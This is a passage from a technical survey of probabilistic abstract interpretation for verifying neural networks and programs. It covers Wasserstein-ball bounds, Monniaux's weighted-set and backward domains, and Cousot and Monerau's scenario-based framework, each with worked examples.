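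Because mass is conserved, an analysis can also treat regions of the input space separately. In the running example, if x1 ≤ −1/2, interval analysis gives s1 ≤ 1/2 and s2 ≤ 1/2, so y ≤ 1. This strip has probability 1/4, so P(y > 1) is at most 3/4. If x1 ≥ 0.8 and x2 lies between −0.25 and 0.25, then s1 and s2 are both at least 0.55, so y is at least 1.1. This box has probability 1/40, so P(y > 1) is at least 1/40. Dividing the undecided part of the square further would bring these two bounds closer together.

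*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an efficient way to find safe and unsafe regions. The method samples near the boundary between the two and uses the samples to build regression trees, which divide the space by a sequence of simple tests. Repeated refinement, prioritized by probability, then narrows the guaranteed range for the probability that the network is safe.

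### A ball around an approximate distribution

A fitted distribution becomes sound if the analysis also supplies a certified bound on its error. The abstract object is then a pair (ν, ε), and γ(ν, ε) contains every probability measure within distance ε of ν. The distance must be one for which the analysis can bound the change when two measures pass through the same layer.

A coupling of two measures μ and ν is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x has distribution μ and x′ has distribution ν. It describes a way to move the mass of μ to form ν. The 1-Wasserstein distance W₁(μ, ν) is the smallest average distance between x and x′ over all couplings. Couplings exist only if both measures have the same total mass, as they do throughout a feed-forward network.

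Suppose f is L-Lipschitz, meaning that the distance between f(x) and f(x′) is never more than L times the distance between x and x′. Applying f to both members of each pair turns a coupling of μ and ν into a coupling of f∗μ and f∗ν, and increases the average distance by a factor of at most L. It follows that

W₁(f∗μ, f∗ν) ≤ L · W₁(μ, ν).

The transformer that sends (ν, ε) to (f∗ν, Lε) is therefore sound. If f∗ν is too complicated to keep, the analysis can replace it with a simpler ν′ and add the distance between f∗ν and ν′ to the radius. The new ball contains the old one by the triangle inequality.

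To bound the probability of an event A, take a coupling with an average distance of at most ε, and choose a number δ > 0. Let A^δ be the event A widened to include all points less than δ away from it. If x lies in A, either x′ lies in A^δ or the two points are at least δ apart. By Markov's inequality, the probability that they are so far apart is at most ε/δ. Therefore

μ(A) ≤ ν(A^δ) + ε/δ.

Applying the same argument to the complement of A gives a lower bound. Without the widening, no bound of this kind would hold. For example, if y is always 1 under one distribution and always 1.001 under another, the distance between the distributions is 0.001, but the probability of y > 1 is 0 under the first and 1 under the second.

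The function in the running example is 2-Lipschitz, since its steepest part is the right triangle, where y = 2·x1. If the input distribution is within a 1-Wasserstein distance of 0.005 from the uniform one, the output distribution is within 0.01 of the exact one calculated earlier, under which P(y > t) = 3/4 − t/2 + t²/16 for t between 0 and 2. With δ = 0.2, this only guarantees that the probability that y > 1 is at most P(y > 0.8) + 0.01/0.2 = 0.39 + 0.05 = 0.44 and at least P(y > 1.2) − 0.05 = 0.19. A smaller δ widens the event less but makes ε/δ larger, and δ = 0.1 raises the upper bound to about 0.45.

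The 2-Wasserstein distance uses the root mean square distance between x and x′ instead of the average. Markov's inequality then applies to the squared distance, so the bound on the probability that x and x′ are more than δ apart falls from ε/δ to (ε/δ)². With the same radius and δ = 0.1, the range for P(y > 1) narrows to about [0.266, 0.361].

Another candidate is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A push-forward never increases it, and it bounds probabilities without any widening. But it equals 1, its maximum, whenever one distribution is continuous and the other consists of finitely many points, so it gives no useful bound for a method that replaces a continuous distribution with points.

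### Certified distances through network layers

*Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) uses such a replacement. It divides the input space into regions Rₖ and moves the mass πₖ of each region to one point cₖ, so f only has to be evaluated at these points. Its theorem gives a ball around the resulting discrete distribution that contains the push-forward of every distribution in the input ball.

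A single Lipschitz constant can make this ball much larger than necessary. A sigmoid function, for example, is steep near zero and almost flat far away from it, and its output always stays between 0 and 1. Figueiredo and colleagues therefore look for numbers αₖ and βₖ such that, for every x,

‖f(x) − f(cₖ)‖² ≤ αₖ‖x − cₖ‖² + βₖ.

If θ is the radius of the input ball and θ_d bounds the error from moving the mass to the points, then √(α_max(θ + θ_d)² + Σₖ πₖβₖ) is a sound output radius in the 2-Wasserstein distance. The βₖ can account for steep regions without adding much to the radius if those regions have little mass.

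The experiments used systems that apply the same function f repeatedly, with fresh noise at each step. For a three-dimensional neural-network layer, the Lipschitz bound after 50 steps was 0.356 and the refined bound was 0.160, while the actual distance, estimated from samples, was about 0.010. The difference was far greater for Mountain Car, a standard control problem. After 50 steps, the Lipschitz bound was 1.1 × 10¹⁴, the refined bound was 3.18, and the estimated distance was 0.068. If f has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, errors shrink instead of accumulating. When each step adds a new error of at most ε before applying f, the radius settles at or below Lε/(1 − L), the solution of r = L(r + ε).

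*Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2026) tracks a certified distance through networks whose weights have probability distributions instead of fixed values, including Bayesian neural networks. For a given input, the first affine layer produces a normal distribution if its weights are normally distributed. The method replaces this distribution with finitely many points and passes them through the activation function. Each point then produces a normal distribution at the next affine layer, and these distributions form a weighted mixture. Before the next activation, the method merges similar components to keep the mixture small.

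Each step has its own error bound. Let rₖ be the certified 2-Wasserstein distance before the k-th activation, mₖ the error from merging, and qₖ the error from replacing the mixture with points. Then

r₁ = 0 and rₖ₊₁ = Lₖ(rₖ + mₖ + qₖ),

where Lₖ combines the Lipschitz constant of the activation function with a bound on the typical size of the next layer's random weights. In a small example with two hidden layers, L₁ is 0.5 and L₂ is 0.41. An error at the first layer shrinks to about a fifth of its size by the output, so a coarse approximation with five points is enough there. The final mixture has five components and a certified distance of 0.12.

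Adams and colleagues also compared the certified bounds with distances estimated from samples. The table gives both relative to the size of the network's output.

| Data set and network | Estimated distance | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.00058 | 0.053 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.00127 | 0.449 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional layers and two random hidden layers | 0.049 | 2.36 |
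| CIFAR-10, convolutional layers with dropout and one random hidden layer | 0.275 | 180 |

On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the bound is about 90 times the estimate with one hidden layer and about 350 times with two. It is this loose mainly because it multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, as if the error always pointed in the direction that each layer stretches most. A relative bound of 180 is sound but gives almost no information about the output. Using more points and merging less makes the bound as small as required, but takes more computation.

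Adams and colleagues also tried arranging the points in a cross along the main axes of each normal distribution. The estimated distance was as small or smaller in every network they tested, but they have no tractable way to certify it.

### Input assumptions and rounding

All these guarantees assume that the first abstract object covers the real input distribution. Suppose the two inputs of the running example are always equal, although each is still uniform on [−1, 1]. Then y is max(0, 2·x1), and it exceeds 1 with probability 1/4. An exact analysis that assumes independent inputs still returns 5/16, because it correctly computes the probability for a different input distribution.

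Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues warn that choosing one precise model despite incomplete knowledge can create false confidence. The remedy is to start with a larger set of input distributions and accept wider bounds. If that set comes from data, it may be guaranteed to contain the true distribution only at a certain level of statistical confidence.

The proofs also treat f as a function on real numbers, whereas a computer rounds after almost every operation. If the executed network differs from f by at most r on every input, pairing the two outputs for each input gives a coupling in which paired points are at most r apart. Adding r to the radius of a Wasserstein ball therefore accounts for the rounding error.

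To remain sound, the analyser must also round lower bounds down and upper bounds up in its own arithmetic, for masses as well as for the ends of intervals. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 ten times gives slightly less than 1. If ten regions each have an upper bound of 0.1 on their mass, an analyser that adds these bounds in the usual way would report that no probability measure satisfies them, although giving each region a mass of exactly 1/10 does. Rounding every partial sum upward avoids the error.

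## Sets with bounded weights: Monniaux's abstract domain

In 2000, Monniaux proposed a kind of abstract object consisting of a list of regions, each with an upper bound on the mass it contains. The regions can come from any classical abstract domain with sound transformers, such as intervals or polyhedra. An existing analysis therefore provides most of what is needed, and the probabilistic part mainly has to manage the bounds.

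### Weights on overlapping sets

An abstract value is a finite list of pairs (Z₁, c₁), …, (Zₙ, cₙ), where each Zᵢ is an ordinary abstract set and each cᵢ is a number between 0 and 1. It stands for every sub-probability measure μ that can be split into parts

μ = μ₁ + … + μₙ

such that μᵢ has no weight outside γ(Zᵢ) and a total weight of at most cᵢ. The sets may overlap. For example, the list ([1, 3], 0.3), ([0, 2], 0.3) allows a weight of 0.6 at the point 1.5, because both parts can contribute to it. At the point 0.5 it allows only 0.3, because that point lies in [0, 2] alone.

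Monniaux begins with a simpler definition, in which the sets are disjoint and μ(Zᵢ) ≤ cᵢ. He gives it up because many program statements are not injective, that is, they can send different states to the same state. Suppose x lies in each of the intervals [−3, −1] and [0, 2] with a weight of at most 0.3, and the program computes x := |x|. The intervals become [1, 3] and [0, 2], which overlap, and the weight of [1, 3] can now exceed 0.3. For example, if x was −1.5 with weight 0.3 and 1.5 with weight 0.3, it is now 1.5 with weight 0.6.

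An analyser could make the sets disjoint again by cutting them into [0, 1), [1, 2] and (2, 3], with bounds 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. These bounds add up to 1.2, although the total weight is at most 0.6. Splitting μ into parts avoids both the error and the cutting, because each part stays paired with its own set.

The general version of the domain also allows joint constraints on the n weights, such as a polyhedron that contains the weight vector. Monniaux's experiments use only the separate upper bounds cᵢ.

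### What each statement does to the list

An assignment f transforms each set and leaves its weight unchanged, so (Zᵢ, cᵢ) becomes (f♯(Zᵢ), cᵢ), where f♯ is the classical transformer for f. To prove soundness, we take any measure μ = μ₁ + … + μₙ that the list represents and push each part forward separately.

1. The measures f∗μᵢ add up to f∗μ, because the push-forward is linear on measures.
2. A push-forward preserves total weight, so f∗μᵢ has a weight of at most cᵢ.
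3. Since f♯ is sound, f sends every point of γ(Zᵢ) into γ(f♯(Zᵢ)). Any point that f sends elsewhere lies outside γ(Zᵢ), where μᵢ has no weight. So f∗μᵢ has no weight outside γ(f♯(Zᵢ)).

The measures f∗μᵢ are therefore a valid split of f∗μ for the new list.

To handle a call to random(), the analyser describes the generator by a second list of sets with bounds on their weights. For a uniform number in [0, 1], this list can be N intervals of length 1/N, each with the bound 1/N. The analyser combines every entry (Zᵢ, cᵢ) of the current list with every entry (Rⱼ, rⱼ) of the generator's list to give (Zᵢ × Rⱼ, cᵢrⱼ). It can multiply the bounds because the new number is independent of the current state. If nothing is known about how a new value is chosen, the analyser instead lets it range over all its possible values and leaves the bounds unchanged.

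A test intersects every set with its condition. In the branch where x ≤ 0.3, for example, the entry ([0, 1], 0.4) becomes ([0, 0.3], 0.4). The bound can't be lowered in proportion to the length, because all the mass may lie below 0.3. The other branch likewise receives ((0.3, 1], 0.4). Where the branches meet again, their measures add up, so the analyser concatenates the two lists. Even if neither branch changes anything, the list now allows a total weight of 0.8, although the program can have at most 0.4.

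Monniaux's thesis, *Analyse de programmes probabilistes par interprétation abstraite* (2001), gives an extreme case. A program sets x to 0 or 1 in an unknown way, tests x, and does nothing in either branch. Before the test, the set {0, 1} has weight 1. The analysis passes {1} with weight 1 to one branch and {0} with weight 1 to the other, so its upper bound on the probability that the program terminates is 2. It has lost the constraint that the weights in the two branches must add up to the weight before the test. Monniaux remedies this by adding the current program position to the state and analysing the program step by step.

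The same loss occurs when analysing a neural network if the analyser encodes ReLU as an if-statement. Treating ReLU as the assignment h := max(0, s) avoids the loss, because the interval [−1, 1] becomes [0, 1] and keeps a single weight.

Loops additionally require widening, a deliberate overestimate that makes the analysis stop after finitely many steps.

### Reading off a bound and shortening the list

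To bound the probability of an event W, the analyser adds the weights of all entries whose sets meet W:

μ(W) ≤ Σ cᵢ, summed over the i for which γ(Zᵢ) ∩ W is not empty.

The other entries contribute nothing to W, and each entry in the sum contributes at most its weight. To compute the sum, the analyser only needs to test whether each abstract set meets W.

The main problem is the length of the list. Four calls to random() with N = 10 turn a single entry into 10,000. Monniaux therefore merges entries, which he calls coalescing. The analyser combines entries that have the same set and adds their weights. If the union of two sets is an abstract set, it can also replace the two entries with that union and the sum of their weights, capped at 1. For example, ([0, 1], 0.4) and ([1, 2], 0.4) become ([0, 2], 0.8).

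Merging equal sets loses no precision, but replacing two different sets with their union does, although Monniaux describes both operations as lossless. The replacement is sound, but in the example it allows the point 0.5 to have a weight of 0.8, where the limit was previously 0.4. A theorem in Monniaux's thesis also implies that the replacement changes the meaning of the list, because once equal sets have been merged, two lists represent the same measures only if they contain the same entries, in any order.

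The theorem is useful in practice because an analyser often has to check whether two abstract values are equal. Monniaux's implementation computes a hash (a short fingerprint) for each set, sorts the entries by hash, and then hashes the whole list. The analyser can then compare two hashes instead of two infinite collections of measures, with a negligible risk of error.

If the list is still too long, the analyser can merge sets that are merely close to each other. Monniaux suggests doing this for sets with high weights, such as [0, 2] and [1, 3] with weights above 0.8, where the smallest interval containing both is [0, 3]. The choice of which sets to merge is made by trial and error, and it affects precision and running time but not soundness.

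### The sum of four uniform numbers

Monniaux tested the domain on a program whose exact output distribution is easy to calculate. The program starts with x = 0 and adds four independent random numbers to it, each uniform on [−1, 1]. The analysis uses intervals for x and divides [−1, 1] into N equal sub-segments of weight 1/N. He ran the analysis with N = 10 and N = 100, then compared its upper bounds with the exact probabilities on short segments of the output range.

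With N = 10, each number contributes an interval of length 0.2, so every combination of four sub-segments gives an interval of length 0.8 for the sum. There are 10,000 combinations, each with a weight of 0.0001. The resulting interval depends only on the sum of the four positions, so in exact arithmetic merging equal intervals leaves 37 entries.

Monniaux shows his results as bar charts. Applying the transformers by hand gives these values for the segment that starts at 0, with half-open intervals so that sets which merely touch don't count as overlapping:

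| Sub-segments of [−1, 1] | Segment for x | Upper bound | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | [0, 0.2) | 0.262 | 0.066 |
| 10 | [0, 1) | 0.465 | 0.299 |
| 100 | [0, 0.2) | 0.086 | 0.066 |

The weights are correct in all three cases and add up to exactly 1. But the analysis becomes less precise about where the mass lies, because each addition lengthens the intervals. When N is 10, four intervals of length 0.8 overlap the segment [0, 0.2). Each may have all its mass in the segment, so its whole weight counts toward the bound. Each of these weights is about equal to the segment's true weight, so the bound is about four times too high.

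The same counting works for other values. The final intervals start at points 2/N apart and have length 8/N. A query segment of length L contains NL/2 starting points, and three more intervals reach into it from the left. Near the centre, where the density is almost flat, the bound therefore exceeds the true probability by a factor of roughly

(NL/2 + 3) / (NL/2) = 1 + 6/(NL).

This gives 4 for the top row of the table, 1.6 for the middle and 1.3 for the bottom, close to the actual ratios. The user can improve the result by asking about a longer segment or by dividing the inputs more finely. If the segment is a single point (L = 0), the true probability is zero, but the bound stays positive for every N.

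*Probabilistic Output Analyses for Deterministic Programs* (Kirkeby, 2020) compares a different approach with Monniaux's experimental analysis and obtains upper bounds that are equally good or better. Kirkeby uses an unmodified classical analysis as a black box and considers only deterministic programs, so all the randomness is in the inputs. In the backward version, the classical analysis returns a set containing every input that can lead to W, and the probability of this set is an upper bound on the probability of W. If every input produces a result, applying the same method to the complement of W also gives a lower bound. Kirkeby points out that Monniaux's framework provides only upper bounds. Later methods for networks also attach lower bounds to the masses.

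### The small network with four boxes

Cutting both inputs of the running example at 0 gives two intervals of weight 1/2 for each, and the product is a list of four boxes of weight 1/4. Interval analysis takes each box through the network separately:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0 | [0, 1] |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 3] |
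| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 3] |

Only the two boxes with x1 ≥ 0 can produce a y above 1, so P(y > 1) is at most 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The exact value is 5/16. The bound is larger because the analysis has to count all the mass in these two boxes, although only 5/8 of it leads to a y above 1.

If the program instead contains an if-statement for each ReLU, the bound rises to 1. In both boxes with x1 ≥ 0, one of the sums s1 and s2 ranges over [−1, 1], so both branches of its test receive the full weight of the box. The resulting four entries all allow outputs above 1, and their weights of 1/4 each add up to 1.

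Smaller boxes tighten the bound only slowly. Cutting each input into four equal parts gives 16 boxes but still a bound of 1/2. With 64 boxes the bound is 13/32, or about 0.406, and with 256 it is 23/64, or about 0.359. From 16 boxes onward, quadrupling the number of boxes halves the bound's distance to 5/16. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For an image with 784 pixels, a single cut per pixel would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

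The domain can also handle an input whose distribution is unknown. Suppose x1 is still uniform, but x2 can take any value in [−1, 1] and may depend on x1. Cutting only x1 into four parts gives four strips of weight 1/4. Interval analysis proves y ≤ 1 for the strip with x1 ≤ −1/2, but not for the other three, so the upper bound on the probability that y > 1 is 3/4. The highest possible probability is actually 1/2, which occurs when x2 is always 1, because y is then x1 + 1. Cutting x1 more finely doesn't lower the bound. In a strip that ends just above −1/2, the intervals still allow h1 and h2 to both be slightly above 1/2, although at most one of them can be positive there.

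### Bounding a function instead of a measure

All these bounds hold for only one description of the inputs. *Backwards Abstract Interpretation of Probabilistic Programs* (Monniaux, 2001) avoids this restriction by abstracting the backward reading of a program. For an output event W, the analysis computes an upper bound on the function g, where g(s) is the probability that a run starting in state s ends in W.

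Its abstract objects are step functions. As Monniaux sets out in the thesis, a list (A₁, α₁), …, (Aₙ, αₙ) represents the function whose value at a point is the sum of the αₖ for all the sets Aₖ that contain it. The list stands for all non-negative measurable functions that nowhere exceed this sum. The analysis begins with W itself and the coefficient 1. When it reaches the start of the program,

P(W) ≤ Σ αₖ μ(Aₖ)

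holds for every input distribution μ. To change μ, one only has to find the new weights of the sets Aₖ.

For an assignment f, the analysis replaces each Aₖ with a set that contains all states f sends into Aₖ, and keeps the coefficients the same. For a test, it intersects the sets from each branch with the condition for that branch and combines the lists. With exact intersections, this doesn't count any state twice, because no state satisfies both the condition and its negation. If a program tests x and then does nothing, the function that is 1 everywhere remains 1 everywhere. The example with a termination bound of 2 therefore gets the correct bound of 1.

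When a program draws a random number, the analysis must average over the possible values, so it cuts the generator's range into slices. For each slice, it finds all states from which some number in the slice leads into Aₖ, and multiplies αₖ by the probability of the slice. In an example from the thesis, a program adds a random amount to x and then checks whether |x| ≤ 1. The amount has a triangular density on [−1, 1] that peaks at 0. If x starts at 1.1, the check succeeds when the amount is at most −0.1, which has probability 0.405. Applying the method with 10 slices gives a bound of 0.5, and 30 slices lower it to about 0.436. As in the forward analysis, the weight of each slice is exact, and the bound is too high because it counts the whole of a slice that is only partly inside the event.

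In the running example, boxes would be a poor choice for the backward analysis, because the condition h1 + h2 > 1 relates two variables and the smallest box around the pairs that satisfy it includes almost every possible pair. Convex polygons work better. Treating each ReLU as a test leaves three cases in which y can exceed 1, and undoing the affine layer turns them into the three regions of the input square from the hand calculation, with areas 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. These polygons each have coefficient 1 and don't overlap, so for uniform inputs the bound equals the exact probability, 5/16. The if-statements that ruined the forward bound don't loosen this one. But the number of cases can double with every neuron, and in high dimensions the weight of a polyhedron is hard to calculate.

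### Random inputs and an opponent

A Markov decision process is a standard model of a system that combines random values with nondeterministic choices, such as the actions of a user or an attacker. In each state, a decision-maker picks one of the available actions, which determines the probabilities of the next states. For a safety analysis, one assumes the decision-maker is an opponent who tries to make failure as likely as possible. Monniaux developed this treatment in his thesis and in *Abstract interpretation of programs as Markov decision processes* (2005).

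The backward analysis then has to average over the values of each random number and take the maximum over the options for each choice. The order of these operations matters. Suppose a program flips a fair coin and an opponent wins by naming the result. If the opponent chooses after seeing the coin, the maximum probability of winning is 1 for either result, so the average is also 1. If the opponent has to choose first, each option wins with probability 1/2, so the maximum is 1/2. Monniaux shows that when there are finitely many abstract sets, linear programming can solve the resulting equations exactly, even for a program with loops.

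For a choice of one variable, the abstract version of the maximum projects each set onto the remaining variables. This can be very imprecise. For example, if a step function consists of five non-overlapping slices stacked on top of each other, each with coefficient 1, their projections coincide and the coefficients add up to 5. The actual maximum is 1, because the opponent can reach only one slice. Monniaux therefore groups the sets that have the same projection and adds the coefficients of only those that share a common point.

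Suppose x1 in the running example is again uniform, but an opponent chooses x2 after seeing x1. The polygon of area 3/4 projects onto the values of x1 between 1/2 and 1, and the two smaller polygons both project onto those between 0 and 1. Adding all three coefficients gives 2 for x1 between 0 and 1/2, and 3 for x1 between 1/2 and 1. Since x1 has probability 1/4 of falling in each range, the bound is 5/4, which is useless. Monniaux's grouping uses the fact that the two smaller polygons don't overlap to lower the bound to 3/4. Since g is a probability, the analysis can also cap the function at 1. This lowers the bound to 1/2, the exact value for the strongest opponent.

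## Separating random choice from program behaviour: Cousot and Monerau

In Monniaux's forward analysis, probabilities enter wherever the program draws a random number, and the analyser has to multiply weights at each of those points. In Cousot and Monerau's 2012 framework, before execution begins, an imaginary oracle makes every random choice the run could need. Together, these choices form a scenario, written ω. Nothing is random within a scenario, so classical abstract interpretation can analyse the program as usual.

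### One behaviour per scenario

Let Ω be the set of scenarios and μ a probability measure on it. The semantics of a program is then a measurable function S from Ω to a set D of ordinary behaviours. A behaviour can be just the final values of the variables, or it can be a complete trace, the sequence of states that a run passes through. If the program also contains choices without probabilities, S(ω) is the set of all traces that remain possible in scenario ω. The probability of a property Φ is the weight of the scenarios whose behaviour has that property:

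P(Φ) = μ({ω : S(ω) ∈ Φ}).

This is the push-forward of μ along S. Di Pierro and Wiklicky, in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, point out that Kozen's stream semantics also makes all random choices beforehand. Unlike Kozen's function, S can also describe runs that never end, because D can include infinite traces. Cousot and Monerau leave the choice of Ω open, so for a network with random inputs, Ω can be the input space.

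Their Example 3 is a program with three random choices:

```
x := 1 with probability 1/2, otherwise x := 2
y := 0 with probability x/3, otherwise y := 1
if y = 0 then
    z := 2 with probability 1/4, otherwise z := 4
else
    z := 1 with probability 1/5, otherwise z := 3
```

A scenario records which option each choice takes, which gives eight scenarios:

| Final x, y, z | Probability |
|---|---|
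| 1, 0, 2 | 1/2 · 1/3 · 1/4 = 1/24 |
| 1, 0, 4 | 1/2 · 1/3 · 3/4 = 1/8 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/2 · 2/3 · 1/5 = 1/15 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1/2 · 2/3 · 4/5 = 4/15 |
| 2, 0, 2 | 1/2 · 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/12 |
| 2, 0, 4 | 1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 = 1/4 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1/2 · 1/3 · 1/5 = 1/30 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1/2 · 1/3 · 4/5 = 2/15 |

The event z = 3 contains two scenarios, so its probability is 4/15 + 2/15 = 2/5. The paper's table swaps the probabilities of y = 1 for x = 1 and x = 2. The swap gives x = 1 a total probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2 but doesn't change the result for z = 3.

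For most programs, S is too complicated to compute. Cousot and Monerau give three ways to simplify it: abstracting the behaviours, merging scenarios, and keeping only the distribution of the results. An analyser can combine all three.

### Running an existing analysis in each scenario

To abstract the behaviours, the analyser replaces S(ω) with an abstract object S♯(ω), such as an interval. Any sound classical analysis can supply this object, because the program is ordinary once the scenario is fixed. If S♯(ω) covers the true behaviour in every scenario, it also does so with probability 1.

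Suppose a program reads an unknown number u between 1 and 4, then sets x to u with probability 0.7 and to 2u otherwise. Ordinary interval analysis of the whole program gives x in [1, 8]. Analysing each outcome of the random choice separately gives [1, 4] with probability 0.7 and [2, 8] with probability 0.3, so x lies in [1, 4] with probability at least 0.7. The true probability may be higher, because 2u also lies in [1, 4] if u is at most 2.

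The behaviours don't have to be numbers. In *An abstract-interpretation based framework for verification and static analysis of probabilistic programs* (2012), the talk that accompanied the paper, Monerau and Cousot reduce each trace to the program points it visits, which gives the probability of taking each branch. They suggest that a compiler could use these probabilities to optimise the likely path without first running the program to collect statistics.

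### Merging scenarios

If Ω is infinite, the analyser can't go through the scenarios one at a time, but it can use a function q to map Ω onto a smaller set Ω′, merging all scenarios with the same image. The merged scenario has the combined weight of its members, and its abstract behaviour is the join of their abstract behaviours, the smallest abstract object that contains them all.

In Example 3, suppose q discards the choice of x but keeps the other two. The two scenarios that end with z = 3 merge into one of weight 2/5, in which x can be anything in [1, 2]. The probability of z = 3 is still exactly 2/5, but the analysis now treats the choice of x as nondeterministic instead of random, so it can only bound the probability of x = 1 between 0 and 1.

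If q also discards the choice of z, two scenarios remain, each with weight 1/2. In one, y is 0 and z lies in [2, 4], and in the other, y is 1 and z lies in [1, 3]. This still proves that z is at least 2 with probability at least 1/2, although the true probability is 9/10. Merging these two scenarios gives z in [1, 4] with weight 1, which is the result of classical interval analysis. Classical abstract interpretation is therefore the special case with a single scenario.

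In the running example, a scenario is a point in the input square, and q can map each point to one of the four boxes from the previous section. The resulting upper bound on P(y > 1) is 1/2, the same as with Monniaux's method.

### Keeping only the law

The function S♯ records which abstract object each scenario leads to. An analyser can save space by discarding this information and keeping only the law ν, the distribution of the abstract objects. For an abstract property Q, ↓Q is the set of all abstract objects contained in Q. Then ν(↓Q) is the probability of the scenarios in which the analysis proves Q, so it is a lower bound on the true probability of Q. If the domain can also express the complement Qᶜ, then 1 − ν(↓Qᶜ) is an upper bound. The framework therefore yields lower bounds directly, although Kirkeby describes it as providing only upper bounds.

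Cousot and Monerau define a law ν to be at least as precise as ν′ if

ν(↓Q) ≥ ν′(↓Q) for every abstract property Q.

For example, let ν put weight 1 on the interval [1, 10], and let ν′ put weight 1/2 on [1, 10] and 1/2 on [1, 20]. For Q = [1, 10], the two weights are 1 and 1/2. For Q = [1, 20] both are 1, and for an interval that doesn't contain [1, 10] both are 0. So ν is more precise, and an analyser may replace it with ν′, just as a classical analyser may replace [1, 10] with [1, 20].

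These lower bounds don't add up like probabilities. Suppose the law gives weight 0.2 to [0, 4], 0.5 to [3, 7] and 0.3 to [6, 10]. All three intervals lie in [0, 10], so the bound for [0, 10] is 1. Only the first lies in [0, 5] and only the last in [5, 10], so the bounds for these halves are 0.2 and 0.3. The missing 0.5 belongs to [3, 7], which overlaps both halves, and the analysis doesn't determine how much of it falls in each. Statisticians call a finite list of weighted intervals like this one a Dempster–Shafer structure.

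With several variables, comparing one property at a time is not always safe. Let ν put weight 1/2 on the small square [0, 1] × [0, 1] and 1/2 on the large square [0, 2] × [0, 2]. Let ν′ put weight 1/2 on the wide box [0, 2] × [0, 1] and 1/2 on the tall box [0, 1] × [0, 2]. Any box that contains the wide or the tall box also contains the small square, and any box that contains both also contains the large square, so ν is at least as precise as ν′ by the definition above. But ν allows half the mass to be at the point (2, 2), which lies in neither box of ν′. Replacing ν with ν′ would wrongly prove that the two variables never both exceed 1.

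Comparing families of boxes as well as single boxes solves the problem. The law ν′ gives weight 1 to the family of all boxes that fit inside either the wide box or the tall one, while ν gives it only 1/2, so the comparison rejects the replacement. With intervals for a single variable, the original order never loses a possible distribution, because an interval that fits inside a union of separate intervals must fit inside one of them.

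### Why fixed layers lift directly

The law doesn't always contain enough information to analyse the next statement. In scenario ω, a statement acts as an ordinary transformer F_ω, and the probability of Φ afterwards is

μ({ω : F_ω(S(ω)) ∈ Φ}).

The scenario appears twice here because it determines both the current state and the statement's effect on it. Suppose x is the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and the statement adds the result of a fair toss to x. If it reuses the same toss, x becomes 0 or 2 with probability 1/2 each. If it uses a new one, x becomes 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In both cases, x has the same law before the statement.

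If the statement uses no random choices, it acts as the same function F in every scenario. The probability becomes

μ({ω : F(S(ω)) ∈ Φ}) = S∗μ(F⁻¹(Φ)),

which depends only on the law of the current state. For x := x + 1, for instance, the probability of x = 4 afterwards is the probability of x = 3 before.

The abstract version works the same way. A sound classical transformer f♯ covers the new state in every scenario, so the analyser can apply it to each abstract object in the law and leave the weights unchanged, as Monniaux does for assignments.

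This covers every layer of a trained feed-forward network, because the weights and biases are constants. An analyst can reuse existing transformers for intervals or zonotopes unchanged, without a new soundness proof. As before, each abstract object has to describe the whole layer, not a single neuron.

A layer with its own randomness, such as dropout, which switches off neurons at random, requires a new transformer. The general theory defines the best one but doesn't give a way to compute it, so someone has to design a transformer by hand. Cousot and Monerau expect this work to be manageable, since most programs contain few kinds of random statement, typically just calls to a random number generator. Kirkeby counts it as a drawback of the framework.

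They also recommend excluding impossible functions from the concrete semantics, which can make the transformer more precise because it has fewer possibilities to cover. If a coin is fair, for example, the analysis needn't allow for a function that gives tails probability 1/3.

### Conditionals with an uncertain branch probability

For a conditional "if b then C₁ else C₂", let p be the probability that b is true. Let ν₁ be the law after C₁ in the scenarios where b is true, and ν₂ the law after C₂ in the others. The law after the conditional is

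ν = p·ν₁ + (1 − p)·ν₂.

Often the analyser has only a set P_b that contains p. It then analyses each branch once and returns the set of all laws that this formula gives for p in P_b.

In one of Cousot and Monerau's examples, x is 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise. The program makes y even if x is 0, and odd if it isn't, so y is even with probability 2/3. Suppose a less precise analysis proves only that x is 0 with probability at least 1/2 and nonzero with probability at least 1/4. Then the probability that x is 0, and therefore that y is even, lies between 1/2 and 3/4.

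Each value of p gives a probability distribution with total weight 1, so the weights of the two branches can't add up to more than the original weight, although they can in Monniaux's forward method.

A condition may also depend on a choice that has no probability, perhaps because an earlier step merged the relevant scenarios. In that case p can be anything in [0, 1], and the branch laws need care. Suppose c is a fair coin and x is chosen in an unknown way, and consider this program:

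```
if x = 0 then y := c else y := 1 − c
```

If x always equals c, then y is always 0. An analyser that still treated c as a fair coin inside each branch would ignore the dependence between x and c and wrongly conclude, for every p, that y is 1 with probability 1/2. Unless the analyser can rule out such dependence, ν₁ and ν₂ must also range over sets, which the framework allows. Cousot and Monerau extend the same decomposition to loops by treating each possible number of passes as a separate case.

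### Unproved rules and Example 18

Cousot and Monerau criticise earlier researchers for adopting rules as axioms without proving them sound with respect to a concrete semantics. To support this, they derive several such rules from their own trace semantics, including Hehner's rule for a conditional, which mixes the results of the two branches with fixed weights c and 1 − c. Their derivation shows that the rule relies on the unstated assumption that the condition has the same probability c in every state. This assumption fails for a test such as x > 0, whose result depends on the state.

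They also count Monniaux's work among the methods that lack such a justification. This is unfair, because Monniaux first extends an ordinary semantics to a probabilistic one and then designs his analysis to match it.

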